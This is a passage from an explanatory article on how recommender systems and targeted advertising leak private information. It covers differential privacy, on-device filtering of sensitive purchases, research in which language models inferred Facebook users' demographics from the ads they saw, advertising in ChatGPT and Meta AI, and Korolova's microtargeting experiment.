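A company can block direct questions by removing names from the examples or telling the model not to answer. The disguised methods are harder to block. Telling the model to vary its recommendations, and having a second model check them for copying, made these methods less successful in a few cases, but the methods still worked overall.

The harm depends on the service. Since the outsider already has the person's history, a successful test on a film site reveals little more than that the person uses it. On a site for people with a particular illness, the same result could reveal a diagnosis. The outsider can also ask the direct question about a single item, which could expose a purchase they only suspected. In that single-item test, Llama 3 scored 1.00 on films but only 0.47 on beauty products.

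Other researchers have tried to find out whether a person's record was in the data used to train a recommender. In *Membership Inference Attack Against Large Language Model-Based Recommendation Systems*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this for systems built on language models. He and colleagues point out in their survey that recommendations that fit someone's history are ambiguous evidence that their record was used, because the system may have learned the same pattern from people with similar tastes.

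### How differential privacy limits what an observer can learn

The defences so far target particular methods, and a new method may get around them. Differential privacy instead limits what any method can learn from the output. A system M satisfies it at level ε (epsilon) if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set of outputs S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

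The number e is about 2.718, and the designer chooses ε. At ε = 0, the person's data has no effect on the output. Larger values let the data affect the output more and give less privacy.

The limit on an observer follows from Bayes' rule, which is simplest here in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after = odds before × P(output | pregnant) / P(output | not pregnant)

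The last fraction compares the chance of the same output under two versions of one person's data. Differential privacy keeps that fraction between e^−ε and e^ε, so seeing the output can multiply or divide the odds by at most e^ε. This limit holds for any conclusion about the person's data, no matter how clever the observer is or what they already knew.

In the earlier example of the prenatal product, 2% of users were pregnant, so the odds before the sighting were 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. The shop was 60 times as likely to show the product to a pregnant user as to anyone else. The sighting therefore raised the odds to 1.22, which is a probability of 55%. With ε = 1, it could raise them by a factor of at most 2.718:

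0.0204 × 2.718 ≈ 0.0555, and 0.0555 / (1 + 0.0555) ≈ 5.3%

| ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest probability of pregnancy after the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 2.2% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 5.3% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 13% |
| 4.1 | 60 times | 55% |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 99.8% |

A company that advertises differential privacy without giving its ε has promised very little, because a large ε gives weak protection. The guarantee also covers only what a person's own data reveals. It does not stop a shop's customer from being exposed by her partner's posts about their baby.

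A privacy guarantee for "one person's data" has to cover their whole history. Suppose a designer protects each purchase separately, so that changing any single purchase alters the probability of an output by a factor of at most e. An expectant mother may buy ten related things. Each replacement can multiply the probability by e, so replacing all ten can change it by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. An observer could then be almost certain of the pregnancy, even though the limit held for each purchase.

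Privacy loss also adds up over repeated outputs. Ten page views, each with fresh randomness and ε = 1, can together reveal as much as one output with ε = 10. The designer therefore has to divide a fixed total ε among everything the system will ever show, which is difficult for a shop that people visit every day.

A personalised page is useful because it depends on the user's data, and differential privacy limits that dependence through the same inequality. The original shop showed the product to 30% of pregnant users and 0.5% of everyone else. With ε = 1, it could keep the 0.5% only by showing the product to no more than 1.4% of pregnant users. To keep the 30%, it would have to show the product to at least 11% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, about 10,800 people who are not pregnant would then see it, up from 490.

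The conflict is milder when the output is not meant for the person whose data needs protecting. A public list of related items should reflect what thousands of people do and doesn't need to reflect Dana's latest purchase. If 5,000 customers have bought two books together, adding a random number of around 20 to the count barely affects the ranking. For a pair that only three customers had bought, the same noise would be far larger than the real count. Random noise therefore most distorts the lists of obscure items, which also reveal the most about individual customers.

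*Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) raises the concern that privacy protections can weaken personalisation. The loss may be greater for groups with little data and for users with niche tastes, while users with mainstream tastes would hardly notice it.

Artificial records are also promising for the worked examples in a prompt, which only have to teach the model the task. He et al. point to earlier work that replaces real users' records with artificial ones generated under differential privacy, but warn that recommendations may suffer. This would protect the people in the examples but not the user asking for recommendations, whose own history still has to be in the prompt.

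Live systems add a further difficulty. By 2011, researchers had shown how to calculate the similarities between items with differential privacy, but only as a one-time calculation without later updates. Methods for data that keeps changing failed when a site had to publish a list for every item. Calandrino and colleagues that year called a differentially private online recommender an open problem.

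### Keeping sensitive purchases off the server

Another approach is to keep the sensitive data on the person's device. *Preserving Privacy and Utility in LLM-Based Product Recommendations* (Khezresmaeilzadeh et al., 2025) proposes a system that sorts a person's purchases, on their own device, into sensitive and ordinary ones. It sends the ordinary purchases to a large model on a server, GPT-4o. A much smaller model on the device, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, makes recommendations from the sensitive ones. The device then merges both models' recommendations into one list of ten, in proportion to the number of purchases of each kind.

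The researchers counted products as sensitive if they pointed to a health condition, and compared two ways of finding them. The first withholds everything in three Amazon categories that cover health and personal care. The second applies a trained filter to each product's description, so it can allow an ordinary shampoo but withhold a treatment for hair loss.

The system was tested on the last 20 purchases of active Amazon reviewers. A list of ten products counted as a hit if any of them was in the same category as the person's next purchase.

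| What goes to the server | Hit rate | Sensitive products the server sees |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 62.6% | 100% |
| Nothing; the small model does all the work | 46.7% | 0% |
| Purchases outside the three categories | 47.4% | 0% |
| The same, plus the small model for the rest | 52.6% | 0% |
| Purchases that pass the trained filter | 59.6% | 22% |
| The same, plus the small model for the rest | 60.6% | 22% |

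Withholding the three categories and using the small model loses ten percentage points, while the trained filter loses only two but lets through more than a fifth of the sensitive products. Those it missed were mostly mild cases, with an average sensitivity of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.54 for sensitive products overall. GPT-4o assigned those scores and labelled the products used to train the filter, so the scores and the filter both depend on one model's classification of what is private. The system added about four seconds to each request on an ordinary laptop.

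The hit rate is a crude measure of what users would lose. The researchers counted hits by category because a system almost never names the exact product someone buys next. The data covered ten categories, so a list with one random product from each would score a hit nearly every time but be useless to most shoppers. The ten-point loss shows that the lists covered people's interests less well, but not how much worse a shopper would find them.

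The 0% figure also overstates the protection. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that withholding whole categories can miss sensitive products elsewhere, such as a book about an illness. They also acknowledge that the system classifies each product separately, so it sends ordinary painkillers to the server even if someone buys them every week, a pattern that could suggest chronic pain. Missing purchases can also reveal information. If a server normally receives 20 purchases per person but gets only 12 from one customer, its operator can guess that the other eight were related to health.

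The proposal relies on the server having no other record of what the person bought. An independent shopping assistant might have no such record, but the shop would, because it processed the order. The proposal also hides nothing from someone who can see the user's screen, because the finished list still includes the recommendations based on the sensitive purchases.

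## Facebook advertisements: reconstructing a profile from the ads a person was shown

An ad in a Facebook feed is a paid recommendation, which Facebook chooses partly by predicting how the person will respond. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026) tested how much a language model could infer about 891 Australians from only the ads Facebook had shown them. The researchers checked the model's guesses against the participants' self-reported gender, age, income, education, employment and party preference. This is inference from outputs, observed by a browser extension that can read the page.

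### Why ads still track sensitive attributes

Meta began removing sensitive options for targeting Facebook ads in January 2022. Its notice to developers, Carolyn Chen's *Updating Meta’s Detailed Targeting options starting January 19, 2022* (2021), gives "Lung cancer awareness", "same-sex marriage" and "Catholic Church" as examples. Advertisers can sometimes still reach much the same people by choosing an innocuous-looking interest that attracts them.

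Targeting also settles only who is eligible to see an ad. Facebook then decides which of those people actually see it, a step known as ad delivery. Whenever there is space for an ad, Facebook holds an auction among all the ads aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

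total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a betting company and a furniture shop both bid $2 and both have a quality score of 0.01. One user has a 3% chance of clicking on the betting ad and a 2% chance of clicking on the furniture ad, so the betting ad wins by 0.07 to 0.05. Another user has a 1% chance of clicking on the betting ad and still 2% for furniture, so the furniture ad wins by 0.05 to 0.03. If unemployed people click on betting ads more often than others, they will see more betting ads, even if the betting company didn't target them and Facebook doesn't know who is unemployed.

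*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) describes predicted relevance as one of three main causes of uneven delivery. Another is competition. If many advertisers want to reach young women, for example, showing them an ad costs more, so an advertiser with a small budget ends up reaching other people. The third is that some groups respond to certain ads more often, so even perfectly accurate predictions would lead to uneven delivery.

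Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the effect in *Discrimination through optimization* by buying different ads with the same target audience and recording who Facebook showed them to. Bodybuilding ads could reach an audience that was more than 80% men, and cosmetics ads one that was more than 90% women. Hip-hop ads could reach an audience that was over 85% Black, and country music ads one that was over 80% white. The audience for the same ad also changed with its budget, from over 55% men when the budget was very low to under 45% when it was high.

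In another experiment, the researchers made the pictures in their ads more than 98% transparent, so people saw a blank white square but a computer could still read the image. Facebook still delivered the ads with "male" and "female" pictures differently. Viewers couldn't see the pictures, so their reactions to them could not have caused the difference. Facebook's software had probably classified the images automatically and predicted who would like them.

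Uneven delivery has continued since Meta removed the targeting options. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook showed ads for "typically female professions" mainly to women (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). The institute classed this as indirect discrimination (MediaLaws, *Impact of Meta's Policy Changes on Gender-Based Discrimination in its Advertising Model*). Corpus and Koenecke found uneven delivery on Google too. A US state agency wanted its ads for small-business support to reach men and women equally, but in 2024 they went disproportionately to users whom Google had labelled male.

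### Uneven delivery in the Australian data

The data came from the Australian Ad Observatory, whose volunteers installed a browser plugin that recorded the sponsored posts in their Facebook feeds. ADM+S, the Australian research centre that runs the project, calls this the largest known collection of targeted ads shown to Facebook users in Australia.

In the first version of their paper, from September 2025, Chen and colleagues measured who had seen certain kinds of ads. The ratios below compare the share of each group's ads that fell into a given category, after adjusting for the other attributes.

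| Type of ad | Groups compared | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | Men to women | 2.3 |
| Gambling | People looking for work to full-time workers | 2.9 |
| Gambling | People who left school before year 12 to people with a bachelor's degree | 2.5 |
| Alcohol | Men to women | 2.2 |
| Politics | Labor supporters to people with no party preference | 1.5 |
| Politics | Greens supporters to people with no party preference | 1.5 |

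Some of these ratios are imprecise. For example, only 34 participants were looking for work, so their true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3. The researchers also could not tell whether advertisers, Facebook's predictions or the users' own clicks caused the differences, but an observer can use the differences to infer a profile without knowing their cause.

One ad is usually weak evidence about a person. In an average week, about 37% of active participants who were looking for work saw at least one gambling ad, compared with 18% of full-time workers. The sample had 359 full-time workers and far fewer jobseekers, so someone picked at random from these two groups had about a 9% chance of being a jobseeker. Learning that the person had seen a gambling ad that week would raise this to about 16%. A language model might do much better with hundreds of ads, if they supported the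 same conclusion and did not all result from the same few clicks.

The ads date from 2021 to 2023, so some ran before Meta removed the sensitive targeting options. Chen and colleagues do not report separate results for the later ads, so their study can't show how much the removal reduced what an observer could learn.

### A browser extension as the observer

Many browser extensions, including ad blockers, coupon finders and translation tools, need permission to read the pages a user visits. Chen and colleagues point out that a malicious extension could use this permission to collect ads and pass them to a language model. Its developer would need no access to Facebook's records and no special skill in machine learning. Even users who worry about hidden trackers may not think of the ads they see as a risk.

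The researchers did not find or build an extension that does this. Their evidence that it is feasible is that the Observatory's own plugin collected the same material, with the participants' consent.

An extension that can read a Facebook page may also be able to read the user's name, posts and groups, which would often reveal more than the ads. Chen and colleagues reply that app-store reviewers are more likely to notice an extension that collects whole pages or browsing histories. That is plausible, but they did not test it. The ads-only result matters most when an observer can see only the ads, or when a user posts little and "likes" nothing. Such a user can avoid the kind of inference Staab and colleagues drew from Reddit comments, but still receives ads.

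### From single ads to a profile

The full collection held more than 700,000 ad sightings from over 2,000 people. Chen and colleagues divided each person's sightings into sessions, starting a new session whenever more than 389 seconds passed between ads. They dropped sessions with fewer than three or more than 50 ads, and people with fewer than three sessions. This left 435,314 sightings in 63,864 sessions from 891 people, an average of about 72 sessions per person and seven ads per session.

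Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap Google model, then worked through the ads in three stages:

1. It turned each ad's picture and text into a short description, with labels for the ad's tone, its industry category and any brands or products.
2. It read the descriptions from one session in order, guessed the person's six attributes and wrote a summary of the session.
3. It read all of one person's summaries in order and made a final guess at each attribute.

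The model was not trained on examples of people whose attributes were known. Gemini's descriptions of the ads were good enough for the purpose, since human checkers accepted 99 out of 100. It wrongly described a woman in a home battery ad as holding a white cloth, but it identified the product and its likely buyers, homeowners interested in solar power.

Condensing the ads also cost far less than sending a model every picture from two years of browsing. But the later stages could use only the clues that Gemini had kept in its descriptions and summaries, so a system that looked at all the pictures directly might find more.

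### How accurate the profiles were

Chen and colleagues compared the final guesses with two baselines built from national statistics. The simpler one gives everyone the most common answer in the Australian population. The last column below shows a baseline that is harder to beat. It gives everyone the most common answer among the participants, based on the published make-up of the sample.

| Attribute | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Commonest answer in the population | Commonest answer in the sample |
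|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, two options | 74.9% | 36.5% | 63.5% (male) |
| Age, seven brackets | 41.2% | 20.8% | 20.8% (25–34) |
| Party, five options | 39.9% | 3.1% | 37.1% (Labor) |
| Education, three levels | 44.9% | 21.8% | 42.0% (bachelor's degree) |
| Employment, three options | 62.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% (full-time) |
| Income, twelve brackets | 9.1% | 9.3% | 16.5% ($104,000–$155,999) |

The population baseline is a weak test because the volunteers were so unlike other Australians. It predicts that everyone is a woman, but nearly two-thirds of the participants were men, so it scores 36.5% on gender. Predicting that everyone is a man would score 63.5% without using any ads. On party preference, the baseline's 3.1% score matches the share of participants who supported the conservative Liberal–National Coalition (28 of 891), while 37% supported Labor and 35% the Greens.

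Gemini's score for party is therefore about 13 times the population baseline but less than three percentage points above always answering "Labor". Its lead on education is just as small. An observer wouldn't normally know the make-up of the sample, so they couldn't have known in advance to always answer "Labor". But the comparison is a better test of how much the model learned from the ads, because a model can score highly just by favouring answers that are common in the sample.

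Gemini looks somewhat better on macro F1, scoring 0.24 on party and 0.34 on education, while always giving the sample's most common answer would score about 0.11 and 0.20. The ads evidently carried some information about both, but far too little to identify one person's politics reliably. Even with about 490 ads from a person, a guess at their party preference would be wrong six times in ten.

The results for gender and age are much stronger. Gemini beat the harder baseline by 11 points on gender and 20 on age, and with nearly 900 people, chance is very unlikely to explain either gap. Its wrong guesses about age were also usually close. In the first version of the paper, 81% of all its age guesses fell in the correct bracket or one next to it. Always guessing 55–64, the best fixed answer, would do so for about 48% of the participants.

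Gemini clearly failed to infer income. Its exact guesses were no better than the population baseline and much worse than always naming the most common bracket in the sample. The guesses were 2.7 brackets out on average, compared with 4.1 for answers drawn at random from the census, and Chen and colleagues argue that they therefore still reveal a person's rough economic position. However, always naming a middle bracket, $52,000–$64,999, would be only about 3.1 brackets out. The ads may reveal a little about income, but calling someone "low-income" on this evidence would often be wrong.

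Two variations made little difference to most of these scores. Telling Gemini about Australian parties, brands and incomes raised accuracy to 41.6% for party and 76.4% for gender. Shuffling the ads lowered accuracy to 70.4% for gender and 38.0% for age, so their order may add some information, but most of it comes from which ads a person sees.

### How little one session reveals

Chen and colleagues conclude that an observer can build a useful profile from a short period of browsing, but the single-session scores give this conclusion little support. *The ads you see reveal a lot about you*, an article from the Australian consumer group CHOICE, repeats the conclusion for the public.

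| Attribute | Gemini, one session | Commonest answer in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 59.1% | 63.5% |
| Age | 20.4% | 20.8% |
| Party | 35.1% | 37.1% |
| Education, four levels | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| Employment, five options | 48.4% | 41.9% |
| Income | 9.9% | 16.5% |

Gemini clearly beat the baseline only on employment. The comparison is approximate because the baseline counts people while Gemini's score counts sessions, and some people contributed many more sessions than others. The researchers instead compared Gemini with random guessing, which scores only 20% when there are five parties to choose from. A model can beat that just by tending to choose popular answers.

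Seven ads contain some information about the person who saw them, since Gemini's macro F1 was higher than that of a fixed answer on every attribute. On gender it scored 0.59, compared with about 0.39 for always answering "male". But an observer who relied on a guess from one session would often be wrong. Combining sessions raised accuracy by 16 points on gender and doubled it on age, the attributes that ads reveal best.

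### Six people and six models

To compare models with people, Chen and colleagues chose 100 sessions that matched the make-up of the sample. Six annotators, with backgrounds including law, privacy, computer science and human resources, guessed all six attributes for each session. Six models from Google and OpenAI did the same.

This is a more relevant test of privacy than the comparison at Bing, because it checks inferences about a person, rather than about web pages, against answers that person supplied.

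| Attribute | Annotators' average | Best model | Commonest answer in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 73.7% | 76% (GPT-5) | About 64% |
| Age | 21.8% | 36% (GPT-4o) | About 21% |
| Education | 33.7% | 51% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | About 42% |
| Employment | 37.8% | 53% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | About 42% |
| Party | 25.0% | 32% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | About 37% |
| Income | 8.5% | 14% (GPT-4o) | About 16% |

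With only a hundred sessions, scores can vary a lot by chance. For a score near 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or five percentage points, so the 95% margin is about ten points in each direction. The annotators' average has a similar error, and six other annotators might have scored higher or lower. Allowing for all of this, a model has to beat the annotators by about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

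The 17-point lead on education passes this test. The leads on employment (15 points) and age (14) are borderline, while those on gender (2), party (7) and income (6) could easily be luck. The test is somewhat cautious because the annotators and models judged the same sessions and so shared some of their luck, but picking the best of six models for each attribute makes the leads look larger than they are. All six models beat the annotators' average on education, employment and age, which supports these three leads, though the models all relied on the same descriptions from Gemini 2.0 Flash and could share its errors.

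A model could have a real lead in accuracy over the annotators without reading the ads any better. The annotators would have scored higher by always answering "bachelor's degree" on education and "full-time" on employment. They may have spread their guesses over all the options, as would make sense for ordinary Australians, without realising that three-quarters of these volunteers had degrees. A model that leaned towards "bachelor's degree" would gain many points from that alone.

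Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead shrinks from 17 points to 5 on education and from 15 to 6 on employment when measured by macro F1, which gives less credit for this. Several other models scored about the same as the annotators on education. Much of the models' advantage therefore seems to come from how they distributed their guesses.

The annotators and the models also worked from different material. The annotators looked at the pictures in the ads, because the researchers thought that reading all the descriptions would overwhelm them. The models received the descriptions, which drew on each ad's title and slogan as well as its picture, with industry categories and brand names already picked out. This may have helped the models with education and employment, where a course provider's name matters more than the look of an ad, but they may have missed visual clues to gender, which people read well. Giving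 both the same material would show how much the difference mattered.

More capable models were better at inferring gender from these sessions. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 60% and GPT-5 scored 76%. On party preference, however, GPT-5 scored only 25%, the same as the annotators. Today's models are well ahead of GPT-5, but even they can't infer how someone votes from seven ads if those ads contain almost no information about it.

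Chen and colleagues did not ask people to judge anyone's full two-year record, so the study's most accurate profiles have no human comparison. The claim that models expose users more than human readers do remains untested for these profiles, which pose the greatest risk.

### Thirteen cents a person

The difference in cost is much clearer than the difference in accuracy. The annotators took about two hours over 100 sessions, which would cost $40 at $20 an hour. Gemini 2.0 Flash processed the same number of sessions in 138 seconds for 18 cents, which is 52 times as fast and 1/223 of the cost.

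Those savings are for the cheapest model, which was 14 points less accurate than the annotators on gender in these sessions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the annotators but cost more to run, and the researchers don't report how much. The reported time also depends on running several copies of the model at once.

At the same rate, describing and profiling all 63,864 sessions would cost about $114, or 13 cents for each person's ads over two years. Paying annotators would cost more than $25,000. The 13 cents excludes the final stage of combining the summaries, but that adds only one more guess per person. At that price, profiling a million users of an extension would cost about $130,000.

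An observer with money could buy demographic data instead of inferring it from ads. Corpus and Koenecke cite earlier research in which data brokers' labels were less accurate than a coin toss, so 75% accuracy on gender is respectable by comparison. Buying data also leaves a record of the sale, whereas a user or regulator might never learn that an extension had been reading ads.

How much errors matter depends on how the guesses are used. A marketer who wants more women to see a message can benefit from guesses that are right three times in four, but an employer who used the same method to find out how an applicant votes would usually get the wrong answer. ADM+S's *Think online ads are harmless?* (2026) lists political preference among the attributes that AI can assess from ads alone, without distinguishing between these uses.

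### Making ads less revealing

One remedy is to deliver ads more evenly. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta built the Variance Reduction System, which adjusts an advertiser's bids when an ad is reaching too many people of one gender or race. For gender, it measures

variance = ½ × (|eligible share of men − actual share of men| + |eligible share of women − actual share of women|)

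A group's eligible share is its share of all the ads Facebook shows to the people an advertiser has targeted. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but 40% of an ad's showings go to men and 60% to women, the variance is 10%. The settlement requires Meta to keep the gender variance within 10% for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 showings.

Meta built the system to reduce discrimination, but it also limits what an ad reveals about its recipient. If an ad goes 90% to women, an observer can guess that a recipient is a woman with 90% confidence, compared with 60% for an ad at the 10% limit. This protection weakens as ads accumulate, because each ad at the limit multiplies the odds by 1.5. Five independent ads that all lean towards women would raise the probability that the recipient is a woman from 50% to 88%.

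Meta's system for balancing ad delivery covers only housing, employment and credit ads. Chen and colleagues suggest extending it to gambling and politics, where they measured large differences. Even then, it would not balance delivery by education, employment status or party preference. Imana and colleagues ran the same ads with and without the system and found that it reduced variance, but each ad reached fewer people for the same money. To balance delivery by race, Meta also has to estimate each user's race from their surname and postcode, which is itself an inference about a sensitive attribute.

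It may work better for an advertiser to replace one campaign with separate campaigns for men and women, each with its own budget. In Imana and colleagues' tests, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. But this approach depends on each advertiser wanting a balanced audience, and a betting company has little reason to pay for one.

A different approach is to stop extensions from reading the ads. Chen and colleagues suggest that browsers could display ads in a separate part of the page that other software cannot easily inspect. Ad delivery would remain as uneven as before, but this would stop the observer in their study from collecting the ads. It could also block the Ad Observatory's plugin, which collected the evidence that jobseekers see more gambling ads.

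## Advertising based on conversations with AI assistants

Facebook works out what a person might buy mainly from what they view and click on. People who use an AI assistant often explain what they want to buy in full sentences, including their budget and their reasons. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 and matches them to users' conversations. By the end of August the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year and had reached more than 40 countries, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Advertisers can't read the chats, but they may be able to infer something about a chat from a user's click on an ad.

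### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

The ads go to adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. A labelled ad appears below ChatGPT's reply, and OpenAI says that ads do not influence the reply itself. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a list of questions and answers for users, sets out which information the ad system uses:

| Information | Personalised ads off | Personalised ads on |
|---|---|---|
| The current chat | Yes | Yes |
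| General location and language | Yes | Yes |
| Ads the user has hidden or clicked on | No | Yes |
| Past chats and memory | No | Yes, unless the user turns this off |

OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Elsewhere, users can turn off personalisation or delete their ad data, though OpenAI may keep the data for up to 30 more days. Users on the Free plan can also turn off ads in exchange for fewer messages. Temporary chats have no ads.

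Advertisers write "context hints" to describe when an ad would be relevant. OpenAI's *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT Ads* gives the example of running shoes for beginners training for their first 5K. The hints guide the matching but are not strict rules. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of the conversation. *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026) says that the system matches ads to queries it writes itself, and that advertisers can't see those queries.

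How much an ad reveals depends partly on those hidden queries. Suppose someone planning a camping trip for six mentions that one child has coeliac disease. An ad chosen using the query "gluten-free camping meals" would reflect the illness, but one chosen using "large camping stove" would not.

An auction then decides which ad appears. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a guide for advertisers, describes it as a second-price auction weighted by relevance. In a second-price auction, the winner pays roughly what it takes to beat the runner-up. The weighting makes it harder for advertisers to place ads in unrelated chats by bidding more. This benefits users, but it also makes each ad better evidence of what the chat was about.

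Someone looking at the user's screen can usually read the current chat too, so an ad based only on that chat reveals little more. But a personalised ad, like a personalised reply, can also reveal something from an earlier chat.

### Which conversations OpenAI excludes

OpenAI tells users that ads cannot appear near sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics. Its *Ad policies* defines the excluded health conversations as those about a sensitive condition that the user, a relative or a close friend has, or about a specific person's serious mental distress. It also excludes conversations that show emotional dependence on ChatGPT or signs of personal vulnerability, such as grief, unstable housing or serious financial hardship.

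Search Engine Journal reports that in April 2026 OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default in chats that ask for medical, legal or financial advice, but kept blocking them in conversations about a user's own health. Those conversations are hard to identify, because a patient can ask about a drug's side effects without mentioning their own illness. If the system relies on the wording, that patient may see an ad.

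In *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, a mid-2026 review for the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry body, Snyder noted that much depended on loosely defined terms such as "sensitive user journeys". The later definitions are more specific, but OpenAI still says the outcome depends on content and context.

OpenAI's exclusions for sensitive topics govern where an ad appears. In its answers to users, OpenAI doesn't say whether a sensitive chat can influence ads in a later, non-sensitive one. It also doesn't name religion or sexual orientation among the excluded topics it lists for users, though the list is not exhaustive.

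OpenAI also has to make inferences to enforce the exclusions. It has to recognise that a chat is about an illness before it can keep ads away from it. To avoid showing ads to children, it estimates users' ages from their stated age, how old the account is, when they use it and what they generally talk about.

### What advertisers tell OpenAI

According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, OpenAI's US privacy policy of 30 April 2026 disclosed that the company may now also receive information from advertisers about what people buy from them. OpenAI uses this information to measure and improve its ads. The data can come from a pixel, which is code on the advertiser's website that reports actions such as purchases, or directly from the advertiser's servers. OpenAI says in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* that advertisers get only aggregated results in return.

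OpenAI can already know that someone asked about engagement rings, and it may now also learn whether they bought one. This doesn't break its promise never to sell users' data to advertisers.

The same policy covers OpenAI's marketing of its own products on other sites. OpenAI shares identifiers for this marketing with social networks and advertising platforms, including cookie IDs, IP addresses and hashed email addresses or phone numbers. Hashing turns an email address or phone number into a fixed string of characters, which another company can match if it hashes the same address or number. OpenAI says it does not share conversations. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default* reports that WIRED found this sharing switched on in two free accounts but not for paying users.

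Since then OpenAI has also let advertisers upload lists of people they want to reach or avoid. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026) describes how the news site 404 Media bought two ads to see how this worked. An advertiser can supply email addresses, phone numbers or the advertising IDs of Android phones, and OpenAI matches them to ChatGPT accounts. It usually deletes the uploaded file within 24 hours. A clinic's list of former patients would be sensitive regardless of what those people had said to ChatGPT.

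### Meta and other providers

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's text and voice conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose posts and ads on services such as Facebook and Instagram, as it announced in *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta* (2025). Meta gave the example that someone who chats about hiking might later see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Elsewhere, users could adjust their ad preferences, but the only sure way to keep their chats from being used was not to use Meta AI.

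Meta promised not to use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show ads. This limits what Meta may use, whereas OpenAI's promise limits where an ad may appear. If Meta keeps its promise, a chat about depression shouldn't affect an ad the next day. But Meta still has to recognise the topic, and it may not recognise a chat about high-fibre recipes as one about bowel disease.

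Meta also shows ads outside the conversation that prompted them. Someone who sees a partner's Instagram feed could notice a sudden run of wedding venue ads without knowing that any chat took place.

Microsoft has shown ads in its assistant since 2023, when the assistant was called Bing Chat. Google began putting ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, in 2025. Both companies can match ads to the conversation, so the same questions arise about what an ad or a click reveals.

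### What a click can tell an advertiser

OpenAI recommends separate ad groups for customers with different needs. A plumbing company, for example, might have one for emergency repairs and another for routine maintenance, each with its own landing page. When someone reaches the emergency page from ChatGPT, the company can infer, without seeing the chat, that they were probably just asking about a leak.

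An advertiser can be sure which ad a visitor clicked by adding a tag to the ad's link, and OpenAI confirms that these tags persist after the click. PPC Land's *OpenAI adds custom audiences to ChatGPT ads as self-serve expands* also describes OpenAI templates that insert the ID numbers of the campaign, ad group and ad.

An invented example shows how strong the inference can be. A company sells halal meal kits and gives the hint "quick evening meals for families fasting during Ramadan". ChatGPT shows the ad 1,000 times. People in chats about Ramadan meals click on it 3% of the time and everyone else 1% of the time. The value of a click then depends on how closely ChatGPT follows the hint:

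| Share of views in Ramadan chats | Clicks from Ramadan chats | Clicks from other chats | Chance that a click came from a Ramadan chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 | 1 | 96% |
| 50% | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| 20% | 6 | 8 | 43% |

Some people who ask about Ramadan meals are not Muslim but are cooking for a guest or planning a school lunch. If four in five of those who ask are Muslim, the chance that a visitor is Muslim is about 77% in the first row, not 96%.

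Advertisers don't know which row of the table they are in, because hints are imprecise and OpenAI doesn't plan to report the prompts behind each ad. In EMARKETER's *ChatGPT advertisers push for prompt-level reporting and stronger placement insights*, ad buyer Zéa Hirsh complains that "we can't see exactly what users are asking when our ads are served". This lack of detail protects users, because advertisers can only guess how much a click means.

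OpenAI also promises that advertisers never receive a user's name, email or IP address, but this covers only what OpenAI sends. When someone clicks on an ad, their browser or phone normally contacts the advertiser's website directly, and the site can read an IP address and any cookies it has already set. If the visitor logs in or buys something, the advertiser can link their name to the probable subject of the chat. Search ads have allowed the same inference for years, but a chat often contains more detail than a search.

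### Korolova's Facebook experiment

Aleksandra Korolova, a computer scientist, showed in *Privacy Violations Using Microtargeted Ads* (2010) that an advertiser could learn a hidden fact about a chosen person even if that person never clicked. Facebook let advertisers target people by details in their profiles, including details that users had hidden from other people. Korolova's method worked as follows:

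1. Find enough public facts about the target, such as a town, a college and an employer, to describe nobody else.
2. Create several ads aimed at that description, each adding a different value of the hidden fact. One might be for women interested in men and another for women interested in women.
3. Check which ad Facebook reports having shown.

Facebook gave advertisers only totals and never named the viewers. But when only one person fits an ad's targeting criteria, a total of one reveals information about that person. Korolova recovered hidden ages and sexual orientations this way. Korolova also notes that when an ad targets people with a hidden attribute, anyone who clicks on it reveals to the advertiser that they probably have that attribute.

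Facebook responded within days by discouraging campaigns with an estimated audience below about 20. Korolova replied that an attacker could create 20 fake accounts to fit the description. The audience would then look large enough but include only one real person.

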